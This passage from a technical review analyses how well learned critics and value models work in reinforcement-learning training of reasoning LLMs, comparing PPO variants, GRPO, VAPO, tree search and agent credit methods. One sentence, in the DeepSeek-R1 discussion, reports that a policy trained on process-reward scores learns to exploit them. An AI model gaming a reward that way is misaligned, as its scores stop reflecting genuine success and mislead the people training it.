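Kazemnejad and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH competition problems. They ran 256 rollouts from each step of a set of solutions and used the share that succeeded as the reference value. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the reference. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to about 65% during training, while estimates from nine rollouts were correct 70–90% of the time throughout. The critic also made some large errors, often giving high scores to prefixes that the policy almost never finished correctly and low scores to prefixes that it almost always did.

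The tolerance of 0.05 is strict for prefixes with values near 0.5. If the true value is 0.5, a critic that predicts it exactly would still miss about 11% of the time because of noise in the 256 rollouts. An estimate from nine rollouts cannot fall within 0.05 of 0.5, because the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. The high accuracy of the nine-rollout estimates therefore implies that most prefixes had values near 0 or 1, where all nine rollouts usually have the same outcome. This means the critic fell short on a set of mostly easy cases.

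A search depends more on ranking, which Kazemnejad and colleagues tested separately. They sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest score to the step with the highest reference value. For most of training, the critic did so about as often as random guessing would, and it improved slightly later. Estimates from nine rollouts were highly accurate on the same test, so noise in the reference values can't explain the critic's result.

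An undertrained critic might have explained it, but the usual check found nothing wrong. *Explained variance* compares a critic's squared error with that of always predicting the average value:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i (V_i - v_i)^2}{\sum_i (V_i - \bar{V})^2}.$$

A perfect critic has an explained variance of 1, and these critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9. A critic can score that well without distinguishing better prefixes from worse ones within a problem. Suppose half the problems are easy, with prefixes worth 0.8 or 1.0, and half are hard, with prefixes worth 0 or 0.2. A critic that outputs 0.9 for every prefix of an easy problem and 0.1 for every prefix of a hard one has an explained variance of 0.94.

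Early in a response, a critic's scores can depend much more on the problem than on the particular attempt. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a critic scored prefixes of eight attempts at each of 128 problems. After 256 tokens, differences between problems accounted for 99.6% of the variance in its scores. Given one successful and one failed attempt at the same problem, it scored the successful one higher 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This rose to 84–92% for attempts that had run for at least 4,096 tokens without reaching an answer, although only 12 to 30 problems still had such attempts. *ExTra* (2026), a study of other signals of prefix value, reports correlations within each problem as its main result and correlations pooled across problems as secondary, because differences in problem difficulty distort the pooled figure.

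Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that the critic's error grew towards the end of a solution, while the error of the rollout estimates shrank. They suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, whereas later steps vary too much for that. Rollouts become more accurate because fewer outcomes remain likely. The critic's growing error is compatible with the better late rankings in *Unlocking the Critic*, because two attempts also differ more as they get longer. A critic can then rank them correctly even if its estimates for both are wrong.

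If rollouts are much more accurate than the critic, they could replace it during training. VinePPO, a method from Kazemnejad and colleagues, does this with nine rollouts per step.

| | 1.1B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per training step with a critic | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per training step with rollouts | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps needed to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
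| Reduction in total time | 3.0 times | 1.5 times |

VinePPO's training steps took longer, but it finished sooner because it needed far fewer of them. For the smaller model, the average step times imply a speedup of about 1.9 times, less than the reported 3.0. Dropping the critic also freed 112 gigabytes of memory for the 7B model. Three rollouts per reasoning step worked better than one, and nine worked better still.

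These responses had at most 1,024 tokens, which favours rollouts, because the computation they need grows with the square of the number of steps. In interactive tasks, rollouts can take too much computation to be practical. *ProAct* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion parameters took 3–6 seconds to choose a single action, so its rollouts use a random policy instead. In the puzzle game 2048, such a policy finishes over 1,000 games in under 3 seconds. These rollouts precisely estimate how well random play would do, which may differ greatly from how well the model itself would do.

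### Why predictions come out flat

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, compared how a critic's predictions and rollout estimates change along a response. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model from Alibaba, and ran 128 to 256 rollouts from each of 19 points in 64 responses. The rollout estimates often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's predictions changed little and sometimes moved in the wrong direction. They call this *value flattening*. Shao and Cheng (2025), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO*, had suggested on theoretical grounds that learned value functions might smooth over such sharp changes.

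Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the loss. Let $m$ be the average prediction over a response, and write each error as $v_t - R = (v_t - m) + (m - R)$. Squaring this gives a cross term, which disappears from the average because the deviations from $m$ add up to zero. What remains is

$$\text{loss} = (m - R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T).$$

Minimizing the first term moves the average prediction toward the outcome. The second term is the variance of the predictions within the response, meaning their average squared distance from $m$, so any variation adds to the loss. Suppose a successful response passes through prefixes with true values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. A critic that predicts exactly these values has a loss of 0.30 on this response, while one that predicts their average, 0.53, at all three points has a loss of 0.22.

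With unlimited data, the loss is still smallest at the true values, because a critic that predicted the same value at every step of a response would have a higher loss on other responses that share some of the prefixes. But a single response contains no information about which of its steps helped. Training on that response alone pushes the critic toward a constant value, so the critic has to learn how the value changes between steps by comparing responses that have little text in common.

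Li and colleagues' second proposed cause is repetition. If the last layer computes $v_t = w \cdot h_t$, where $h_t$ is the network's internal summary of the prefix, then token $t$ changes the weights $w$ in proportion to $(v_t - R)\,h_t$. Neighbouring prefixes differ by one token, so their summaries are nearly the same and their updates point in nearly the same direction. The critic therefore learns far less from thousands of tokens in one response than it would from thousands of separate examples, and the updates tend to move all the nearby predictions together. In the trained critic, updates from distant tokens were indeed less alike than updates from close ones.

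The team studied flattening in FrozenLake, a game where the true values are known. An agent must cross a slippery grid to a goal without falling into a hole, and the value of a square is the chance of reaching the goal from it. As the grid grew, the critic's predictions became smoother and less accurate. But Li and colleagues kept the training settings fixed, so each square on a larger grid may have had less training. The experiment shows that flattening also occurs outside language, but it can't separate the proposed causes from a shortage of data.

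The proposed remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each response (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through), plus a fourth at 95% for responses of 6,144 tokens or more. The policy's updates still use the critic's predictions at every token. Averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks, the 4B model's accuracy rose from 37.6% with ordinary PPO to 45.6%, against 39.3% with GRPO. The 8B model gained less over PPO, rising from 48.5% to 50.5%. The critic's error in tracking changes within a response fell by 36%, 11% and 21% at the 30%, 60% and 90% marks, but the new critic was trained at those same points, so these figures may overstate the improvement.

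The ablations only partly support the redundant-updates explanation. As it would predict, training on three, four or eight points worked well, and the benefit mostly vanished with 16 or 64. But three points chosen at random gave 36.6% accuracy, slightly worse than ordinary PPO, even though random points in a response of thousands of tokens are almost never neighbours and should also avoid most redundant updates. Random points may do worse partly because they can miss the ending. Without the extra point at 95%, accuracy was 44.1% and 18% of the model's outputs were repetitive, compared with 1% when it was included. Most of the gap between fixed and random points remains unexplained.

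### Building a value out of increments

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, tested only whether the critic gets the direction of change right. They sampled eight responses to each of 64 training problems and ran 128 rollouts from each of nine points in every response. In one response, the policy moved from a correct line to the false claim that an equation had only one solution, and its estimated chance of success fell by 0.99, while the critic's prediction rose by 0.04. Across all pairs of neighbouring points where the rollout estimate changed, the PPO critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Many of the changes were small compared with the noise in 128 rollouts, so even an exact critic would not have reached 100%, but it should have done better than chance.

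Their alternative critic comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose the policy is at prefix $s$, with value $V(s)$, and writes token $a$. The new value is the probability of success given that it wrote $a$. Bayes' rule gives the odds of success, meaning the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

$$\frac{V(s \oplus a)}{1 - V(s \oplus a)} = \frac{V(s)}{1 - V(s)} \cdot \frac{\Pr(a \mid s, R = 1)}{\Pr(a \mid s, R = 0)}.$$

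The last factor is the ratio of how often the policy writes $a$ here in successful responses to how often it does so in failed ones. In the earlier example of 99² − 98², the policy starts with a 60% chance of success, or odds of 1.5, and factors first in a quarter of its solutions. It does so in 37.5% of its successful solutions and 6.25% of its failed ones, a ratio of 6. The odds after factoring are therefore 1.5 × 6 = 9, which correspond to a value of 0.90.

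Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-odds of any prefix are the log-odds of the bare problem plus one increment for each token. Wang and colleagues build their critic the same way. The network outputs an increment at every position, and the prediction is

$$v_t = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{t} f(s_i)\Bigr),$$

where $f(s_i)$ is the output at position $i$ and $\sigma$ converts log-odds back into a probability. The target is still the final reward, but cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicted probabilities, replaces squared error. Each increment affects every later prediction, so it learns from all of their errors.

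The identity holds for the true values of a fixed policy, but the learned increments may not match the true ratios. The sum also does not restrict what the critic can predict, since any sequence of probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 has a matching sequence of increments, so any improvement must come from easier learning.

The new critic design improved tracking only slightly. With the policy held fixed and the same cross-entropy loss for both critics, it raised sign accuracy from 50.7% to 52.7% overall, and from 51.1% to 53.9% on changes larger than one standard error. Yet in full training runs, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.6% to 41.6% for a 4B model and from 37.5% to 45.9% for an 8B model. It seems odd that a two-point gain in the critic's sign accuracy should raise the policy's benchmark scores by seven or eight points.

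The puzzle comes partly from comparing different experiments. When policy and critic trained together, the gap in sign accuracy widened to between 3.9 and 6.8 points over the last four checkpoints. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the policies, because each critic scored responses from its own policy. At the last checkpoint, the rollout estimate changed between neighbouring points 68% of the time under TPPO but 49% under PPO, where outcomes were more often decided early.

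Wang and colleagues also report a much larger gain, of 15 to 20 points, in how often the sign of the advantage $R - v_t$ agreed with the sign obtained from rollouts. This is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The advantage is positive for any prediction below 1 when a response succeeds ($R = 1$), and negative for any prediction above 0 when it fails ($R = 0$). The new critic can only output numbers between 0 and 1, so it cannot get these signs wrong, except where the rollout reference is exactly zero. An ordinary critic is unbounded and gets the sign wrong whenever it predicts more than 1 for a success or less than 0 for a failure. Much of the gain could therefore come from keeping predictions in range, which doesn't require any ability to follow a solution.

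Keeping predictions in range may itself help, because an out-of-range prediction can give the advantage the wrong sign and make PPO discourage steps in a correct solution. An ordinary critic with bounded outputs and the cross-entropy loss beat standard PPO but stayed below the full method. The summed critic with squared error deteriorated early and did worse than the other versions, so the sum does not work on its own. The full method had smaller gradients, and its policy kept more variety for longer. These effects accumulate over hundreds of updates, so steadier training could account for a large part of the improved scores even if the critic got hardly any better at predicting whether a step helps or hurts.

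### Whether one pass is enough

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger critics estimate values more accurately. They froze the policy so that the true values stayed fixed, and trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size with different random seeds. They then compared the critics' estimates with rollout estimates for 14,190 prefixes. Although larger language models are usually better, the critics' average error was about the same at every size. It also varied sharply between seeds at each size.

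They explain the result with an argument from complexity theory:

1. An ordinary critic computes its score in one pass through a fixed number of layers.
2. Transformers of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that shallow circuits of moderate size can solve, with a great deal of work in parallel but few steps in sequence.
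3. In some decision problems, computing the value of a state is as hard as any problem in P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.
4. TC⁰ is smaller than P. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

Therefore, no ordinary critic can represent the values in those decision problems, however wide its layers are. A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can solve every problem in P, so a critic that reasons in text before giving a score does not have the same limitation.

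The argument is valid, but it covers worst cases. Theorists constructed the hard decision problems for the purpose, and nothing shows that values in ordinary mathematics are similarly hard to compute. The theorem also concerns optimal values, under the best possible choices, whereas a critic predicts the success of one particular policy. It rules out exact answers on inputs of every length, but a useful critic only needs to be roughly right on prefixes of a few thousand tokens. It also assumes that the length of the reasoning can grow with the problem, while Shan and colleagues' critic writes about 300 tokens. They acknowledge that practical limits on length leave a gap between the theory and their method.

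The experiment supports the argument only loosely. Performance stayed flat across sizes, as the theory would predict. But a limit on what a network can represent would affect all seeds equally, so the large differences between seeds suggest that training also limits performance.

The proposed critic, part of the GenAC method, reads the problem and the partial solution, writes an analysis, and ends with a whole number from 0 to 10. Its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average success rate. The critic first learns to imitate analyses written by GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. It is then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward of $1 - (R - v)^2$ for a prediction $v$, so more accurate predictions get a higher reward. Unlike the ordinary critics, GenAC critics improved steadily with size and varied little between seeds.

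| Critic | Squared error with information about the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, by prompting alone | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, untrained | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| After imitating GPT-5's analyses | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

GPT-5 was far better at math than the policy it was evaluating, yet its error was more than twice that of the trained 8B critic. A strong model can recognize that a partial solution is correct so far without being able to predict whether this particular policy will make a mistake later. Including a line about the policy's size and success rate reduced the error a little, and training on the policy's actual results reduced it much more. An ordinary critic trained on the same kind of results had an error of 0.067. The reasoning critic had a lower error even without the information about the policy (0.058) or without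 the imitation stage (0.056), so neither alone accounts for its advantage. The gap was wider on unfamiliar problems. On AIME 2024, a set of harder competition problems, the reasoning critic's error was 0.025, compared with 0.052 for the ordinary critic.

In a ranking test, Shan and colleagues sampled several next steps from a prefix and ran 32 rollouts from each to determine the best step.

| Candidates | Random guess | Ordinary critic | Reasoning critic |
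|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.604 | 0.711 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.388 | 0.492 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.204 | 0.332 |

With eight candidates, the reasoning critic found the best step a third of the time and the ordinary critic a fifth. Relative to guessing, the ordinary critic did no worse with eight candidates than with four, although Shan and colleagues describe it as falling towards chance. All of the figures are hard to interpret because the reference is noisy. With 32 rollouts, an estimate near 0.5 has a typical error of 0.09, so the apparent winner among similar steps is partly luck. The test also scores a choice that is nearly as good as the best the same as a terrible one.

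GenAC's gains in training were modest. It averaged 51.9% over six mathematics benchmarks, against 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for VC-PPO, a version of PPO that trains an ordinary critic in advance. Two further runs of VC-PPO scored 51.2% and 50.9%, so GenAC's single run was 0.7 points above the best of three. Nearly all of its lead over the first VC-PPO run came from two benchmarks, and the scores on the other four differed by less than a point. The team estimates that GenAC takes 2.1 times as much computation per training iteration as PPO, and that VinePPO with four rollouts per segment takes 4.3 times as much. The extra computation comes from scoring up to about 33 positions in each response, and scoring fewer would reduce it.

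### From a better critic to a better policy or search

None of these training runs isolates the effect of accuracy. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' comparison, PPO credited a step with the final reward minus the critic's prediction, so the credit included the luck of all later steps. VinePPO credited it with the rollout estimate after the step minus the one before, which removes most of that luck. Its better results may therefore come as much from the different formula as from the more accurate values. SP³O and TPPO kept PPO's formula, with $\lambda = 1$, but they also changed how steadily the policy trained. Li and colleagues point out that critic errors cancel only on average. In a finite batch they can still distort an update, and when PPO reuses the batch, they can also affect which updates it cuts short. A better critic can help in any of these ways, and measuring its accuracy is not enough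 to tell which.

The critic's accuracy matters more directly when its score replaces the final reward. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) stops most responses partway and assigns credit to the last 10,000 tokens using only the critic's score ($\lambda = 0$). It does this only on problems where the critic's recent predictions matched the results of complete rollouts, and it still finishes a quarter of the responses on those problems as a check. Runs that used the critic this way on every problem stopped improving early.

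None of the four studies ran a search. They measured critics on prefixes that the policy wrote unaided, whereas a search uses the critic's scores to choose which prefixes to extend, and so favors prefixes that the critic overrates. Squared error and explained variance are especially poor measures of a critic's usefulness in beam search, which only compares prefixes of the same problem. A critic that predicted each problem's difficulty perfectly but gave every attempt at a problem the same score would do very well on both measures, but it would not help the search choose between prefixes.

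## Training runs that kept, repaired or dropped the critic

GRPO gives a policy about as much guidance as such a critic would, with one number for the difficulty of each problem and no information about the steps. Some developers have trained strong reasoning models this way, while others have kept a critic, repaired it and reported better results. Both sides' evidence comes from a few expensive runs in which several things changed at once, so it is much clearer which recipes can work than why they work.

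### One number per problem

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, dropped the critic to save computation. If the $G$ responses to a problem earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, every token of response $i$ receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

If 4 of 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one response is correct, it gets +3.87 and the others get −0.26, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

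The mean reward of the sampled responses needs no training, and it cannot lag behind the policy because the policy has just generated those responses. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO keeps two models in memory instead of PPO's three, but it usually needs far more samples per problem.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. If a policy opens with the false claim that 99² = 9701, corrects it and reaches 197, the claim earns as much credit as the correction. But the same opening also appears in failed responses, where it receives negative credit. Subtracting any baseline that does not depend on the chosen token leaves the average update unchanged, so apart from the rescaling by the standard deviation, uniform credit moves the policy in the same average direction as exact advantages would. The updates are noisier, and GRPO compensates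 by using more samples.

PPO with $\lambda = 1$ assigns credit in a similar way to GRPO, even though it also trains a critic. Both methods subtract a baseline from the final reward, so the credit for each step also depends on chance in the steps that follow. The critic makes credit much more local only when $\lambda$ is below 1.

### Why DeepSeek did without critics, step scores and tree search

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is the best-known case for doing without a critic. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a 671-billion-parameter base model, using GRPO with 16 responses per question. The rewards came from answer matching, unit tests and a format rule. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later up to 65,536. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, which shows that large gains don't require a critic.

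The report gives two reasons for leaving out the critic. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train, because it has to predict the final reward from an unfinished response, and a model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. A prefix still has a well-defined value despite these revisions. If the policy usually repairs a certain mistake, the value after that mistake is high. But early text is then a weak predictor of the outcome, so even a good critic may add little information there beyond the group's mean.

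DeepSeek also compared PPO and GRPO directly on MATH, with a much smaller model that uses 2.4 billion parameters per token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the common setting $\lambda = 0.95$ and came close to it at $\lambda = 1$. The comparison therefore supports GRPO more for its lower computing needs and easier tuning than for its final accuracy. The two methods also differed in how they penalized the policy for drifting from its starting point.

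Early in the R1 project, DeepSeek tried PRMs and MCTS and abandoned both. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, summarizes the reasons given in the R1 report. For PRMs, it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A policy trained on a PRM's scores also learns to exploit them, and the PRM then needs retraining. These objections concern PRMs as training rewards. A search with a fixed PRM avoids the retraining but still depends on well-defined steps and accurate judgements of them.

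DeepSeek objected to MCTS because the search needed a fine-grained value model, which the team found hard to train. The policy therefore could not keep improving through repeated search and training on the results, as AlphaGo Zero had. This was one team's experience with a search over tokens, where the value model has to distinguish far more prefixes than in a search over lines.

Even a critic with exact value estimates discourages a wrong step that the policy later notices and repairs, but it also credits the repair, which raises the chance of success. GRPO discourages the wrong step just as much on average, because responses that contain it fail more often. These facts weaken a further argument against critics, that discouraging such steps interferes with learning to notice and repair mistakes, which is part of what long reasoning is supposed to teach. The argument has more force against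 scoring steps by correctness, which would penalize the wrong step even if the policy always recovered from it.

### How a badly prepared critic ruins a run

In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) investigated why PPO fails on long chains of thought. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on competition mathematics with standard PPO. Accuracy on held-out problems fell as soon as training began, and responses became much shorter. The checker's reward did not depend on length, so the shortening had to come from the credit PPO gave each token.

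Yuan and colleagues trace part of the problem to how the critic is initialized. Developers often copy it from a reward model, which learned to score only complete responses. Such a model tends to give a lower score the earlier a response breaks off, so its predictions rise along a response whatever the policy writes. PPO counts this rise as progress and gives the early tokens too much credit. Yuan and colleagues conclude that this drives the policy towards short responses. They don't explain this last step in much detail, but the shortening disappeared once they had trained the critic properly beforehand.

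The rest of the problem lies in what the critic learns to predict. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) describes a target that many implementations use, which adds the estimated advantage to the critic's old prediction. With the final reward as the only reward, this target works out as

$$v_t + \hat{A}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1}\,v_{t+l} \;+\; \lambda^{T-t}R.$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, the reward's weight in the critic's target 100 tokens away is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, and the other 99.4% comes from the critic's later predictions. At 1,000 tokens, the reward's weight is below $10^{-22}$. Repeated updates can still carry information backwards, but only about 20 tokens at a time if each prefix has to learn from the ones after it, and the policy changes in the meantime. With $\lambda = 1$, the target is $R$.

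The repaired method, VC-PPO, first freezes the policy and trains the critic on the outcomes of the policy's responses. The critic's loss falls quickly at first, then slowly. The VC-PPO paper interprets the quick fall as the critic finding the right range of scores, and the slow fall as the critic learning which tokens matter. In the main training, VC-PPO uses $\lambda = 1$ for the critic's target and a lower $\lambda$ for the policy's advantages.

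| Method | AIME accuracy, 8,000-token limit | AIME accuracy, 16,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6% | |
| Pretrained critic, same λ for critic and policy | 29.4% | |
| GRPO | 35.8% | 38.9% |
| VC-PPO | 41.9% | 48.8% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 5.6% to 49.0%, compares PPO at the shorter limit with VC-PPO at the longer one. With both at the shorter limit, the score still rises from 5.6% to 41.9%. VC-PPO leads GRPO by 6 to 10 points, on a benchmark where reliably solving one more problem adds 3.3 points. That lead did not extend to other subjects. At the longer limit, GRPO scored 49.4% and VC-PPO 48.8% on graduate-level science questions, and GRPO scored 12.6% and VC-PPO 12.8% on programming problems.

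Three of the four benchmark scores in the table's second row are identical to those of a run with $\lambda = 1$ for both critic and policy, which suggests that the two are the same run. If so, removing the separate settings did not bring back the decaying reward, so the drop from 41.9% to 29.4% came from using $\lambda = 1$ for the policy. With the critic's $\lambda$ fixed at 1, a policy $\lambda$ of 0.9 gave 34.3%, 0.95 gave 41.3% and 0.99 gave 41.9%.

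This result conflicts with the advice in *Le Critique* against lowering $\lambda$. It also seems to contradict DeepSeek's test, in which raising $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1 greatly improved PPO. The two tests are compatible if $\lambda = 0.95$ harms training mainly through the critic's target. DeepSeek's change would have removed that harm, and VC-PPO removed it while keeping the less noisy credit for the policy. The best setting then depends on whether the reduction in noise outweighs the critic's errors.

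The recipe is also sensitive to how long the critic is pretrained. After 100 further steps of training, runs whose critics had 50, 100 and 150 steps of pretraining scored 20.6%, 30.1% and 25.1%. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic. Ordinary variation between runs could also explain the five-point drop between 100 and 150 steps, in which case several of the smaller differences in the paper mean little.

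### What VAPO added

*VAPO* (2025), also from ByteDance, combined these repairs with five further changes and scored 60.4% on AIME 2024. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter base model, DAPO, a refined version of GRPO without a critic, had scored 50%, and DeepSeek's own GRPO run had scored 47%. Three repetitions of VAPO all peaked at 60 or 61%, so luck in a single run is unlikely to explain the ten-point lead over DAPO.

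Its main new idea is to make the policy's $\lambda$ depend on the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

A token's credit then depends mostly on how the critic's prediction changes over the next $1/(1-\lambda) = 0.05\,l$ tokens, or 5% of the response. This makes $\lambda$ 0.98 for a 1,000-token response and 0.998 for a 10,000-token response. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95, credit depends mostly on about the next 20 tokens, however long the response is.

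Even with this longer view, the final reward contributes almost nothing to the credit most tokens receive. In a long response, its weight in the first token's credit is about $e^{-20}$, or two parts in a billion. It becomes noticeable only near the end, at about 14% for a token with a tenth of the response still to come. Nearly everything the policy learns about its early steps therefore comes from changes in the critic's prediction. Shao and Cheng argue on theoretical grounds that adjusting $\lambda$ cannot supply distinctions between steps that the critic has failed to learn. They also expect the difference between neighbouring values to be tiny and noisy early in a long response.

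VAPO's score is thus indirect evidence that its critic learned something useful about steps, unlike the critics that tracked changes in value no better than chance. But the paper does not compare the critic's estimates with rollouts. Its ablations remove one change at a time, and other parts of the recipe may have made up for the critic's errors.

| Change removed from VAPO | AIME 2024 accuracy |
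|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Pretraining of the critic | 11% |
| Separate λ for critic and policy | 33% |
| λ that depends on length | 45% |
| More room for unlikely tokens to gain probability | 46% |
| Equal weight for every token in the batch | 53% |
| Extra imitation of correct responses | 54% |
| 16 responses to each of 512 problems, in place of one to each of 8,192 | 55% |

The individual losses add up to 123 points, but VAPO scores only 55 points above ordinary PPO, so the changes depend heavily on one another. The three changes that concern the critic matter most. With a fixed $\lambda$, VAPO would have scored below DAPO, even with its pretrained critic.

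The table shows that a critic-based run needs a well-prepared critic. Testing whether training with a critic works better than training without one would require two recipes that are otherwise the same. VAPO took two of its changes from DAPO but not its imitation of correct responses, and without that imitation it led DAPO by only 4 points. VAPO also matched DAPO's score in 40% fewer training steps, but the saving in computation is smaller because each step also has to train the critic.

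*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used a much simpler recipe of plain PPO with a learned critic, a rule-based reward and $\lambda = 1$ throughout. According to the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), it achieved large gains without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy. *VAPO* notes that *Open-Reasoner-Zero* only matched methods without a critic. This is roughly what one should expect at $\lambda = 1$, where the critic supplies only a baseline.

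### Tree search during training with only a checker

Training can use tree search without a good critic because the answers are known. *DeepSearch* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) builds an MCTS tree for each hard problem and marks finished solutions by matching their answers to the known ones. No model scores the unfinished solutions. The search chooses which prefix to extend next by comparing all the unexplored ends of the tree, using checked results from earlier solutions and a small bonus for depth.

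After each round, the search sends a reward back along one path. If it found a correct solution, it sends +1 back along that solution's path. Otherwise it sends −1 back along the path of the wrong solution the policy generated with the most confidence. Step $i$ of $l$ receives the fraction $i/l$ of the reward, with a minimum of a tenth. In a correct ten-step solution, the second step gets 0.2 and the ninth gets 0.9, regardless of how much each contributed.

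These scores grow with a step's position, and a step that has once led to a correct solution keeps its positive score even if later attempts through it fail. They are therefore not value estimates, and the second property makes them closer to solvability. Training calculates each step's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the tree's finished solutions from the step's score, so steps in the same solution can get different credit without a critic.

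Wu and colleagues started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already had 24,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning.

| Further training | GPU hours | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70% |
| 325 ordinary steps | 326 | 61.78% |
| 1,875 ordinary steps | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| 50 steps with tree search | 330 | 62.95% |

With the same compute, the search added 1.2 points, a small gain, but ordinary training was no longer improving the model much. A training step with tree search took more than six times as many GPU hours as an ordinary one, and a single tree for a very hard problem took about 18 minutes. The method therefore usually searches only on problems where four trial attempts have all failed, and it stores correct solutions for reuse.

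The ablations suggest that search alone is not enough and that, as with critics, much depends on how the method turns final rewards into credit for steps. The first version, which used a simpler rule for sending results back, lowered the average to 60.27%, below the starting model's. Better rules for assigning credit raised it to 62.32%, and comparing prefixes across the whole tree added the last 0.63 points.

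### Agents and current practice

The choice is harder for agents, meaning models that act through tools or in simulated environments over many turns. Uniform credit becomes cruder as the number of decisions grows. Rollouts from the middle of a task also take more computation, because the software has to restore the environment to its earlier state and run the agent to the end of the task. A critic needs only one pass, so agent training seems like the natural place to bring critics back.

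Published work does not show a general return to learned critics. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO as a widely used foundation for training agents because it needs no separate value model. Much new work adds finer-grained credit assignment to GRPO. The paper's method, PROVER, uses a language model to compare successful and failed attempts and pick a short segment that may have made the difference. The agent then runs eight rollouts from just before the segment and eight from just after it. If the success rate is higher from after the segment, the segment receives the difference as extra credit.

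They compared it with other sources of credit on a household simulator, a simulated shop and a question-answering task. The scores below are for a 4-billion-parameter model, and the times are for the household simulator.

| Method | Where credit for parts of an attempt comes from | Average score | Minutes per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | nowhere | 60.1% | 3.4 |
| SPO-chain | rollouts at many fixed points | 60.6% | 6.7 |
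| CriticSearch | a language model's judgement of each action | 62.3% | 4.6 |
| PROVER | rollouts around one chosen segment | 64.4% | 3.7 |

GRPO did not improve when given the same number of extra rollouts as complete attempts, scoring 59.8%. On all three tasks, choosing the segment at random also did worse than letting the language model choose it. So a fallible model can be useful for deciding where to run rollouts, even if its judgement is never used to calculate the credit.

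PROVER's credit estimates are still noisy. If a segment makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time, eight rollouts on each side will show a false improvement about 40% of the time. PROVER keeps these false improvements because it discards only estimates that are zero or negative. The comparison also doesn't include a conventionally trained critic, which might have done better with the same computation.

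Some agent developers use critics. *ChatR1* (2025) used PPO with a critic at $\lambda = 1$ to train an agent that searches for information during a conversation, because earlier work had found PPO more stable than GRPO. Research on critics has also revived in 2026, with methods such as SP³O, GenAC and Wang and colleagues' TPPO. Research on methods without a critic remains at least as active, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core methods of assigning credit, of which learned value functions are only one family.

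*VASPO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic, but not the policy, a reference solution alongside the unfinished response. The critic still predicts whether the policy will succeed without the solution. Adding the solution reduced the critic's error most towards the end of a response. Together with a second change, which adjusts the credit of individual tokens, this raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 2.59 points over PPO for one model and by 1.81 for another. Such a critic could not guide a search on a new problem, where there is no reference solution.

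## How process reward models are labelled and tested

A process reward model (PRM) has to score steps on new problems without a reference solution. It is trained on solutions whose steps are already labelled, and what its scores mean depends largely on where those labels came from.

### Where step labels come from

The first labels came from people. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used grade-school maths problems to compare training on human labels for each step with training on final answers alone. Both approaches produced about the same share of correct answers, but achieving a low rate of faulty reasoning required step labels or a reward model that imitated them. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a large collection of human labels on model-written solutions to MATH problems. Annotators labelled each step as good, neutral or bad, and later developers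 have usually counted neutral steps as correct. Human labelling is slow and expensive, and harder problems need more expert annotators.

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2024, replaced the annotators with rollouts. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, followed its recipe on a large scale:

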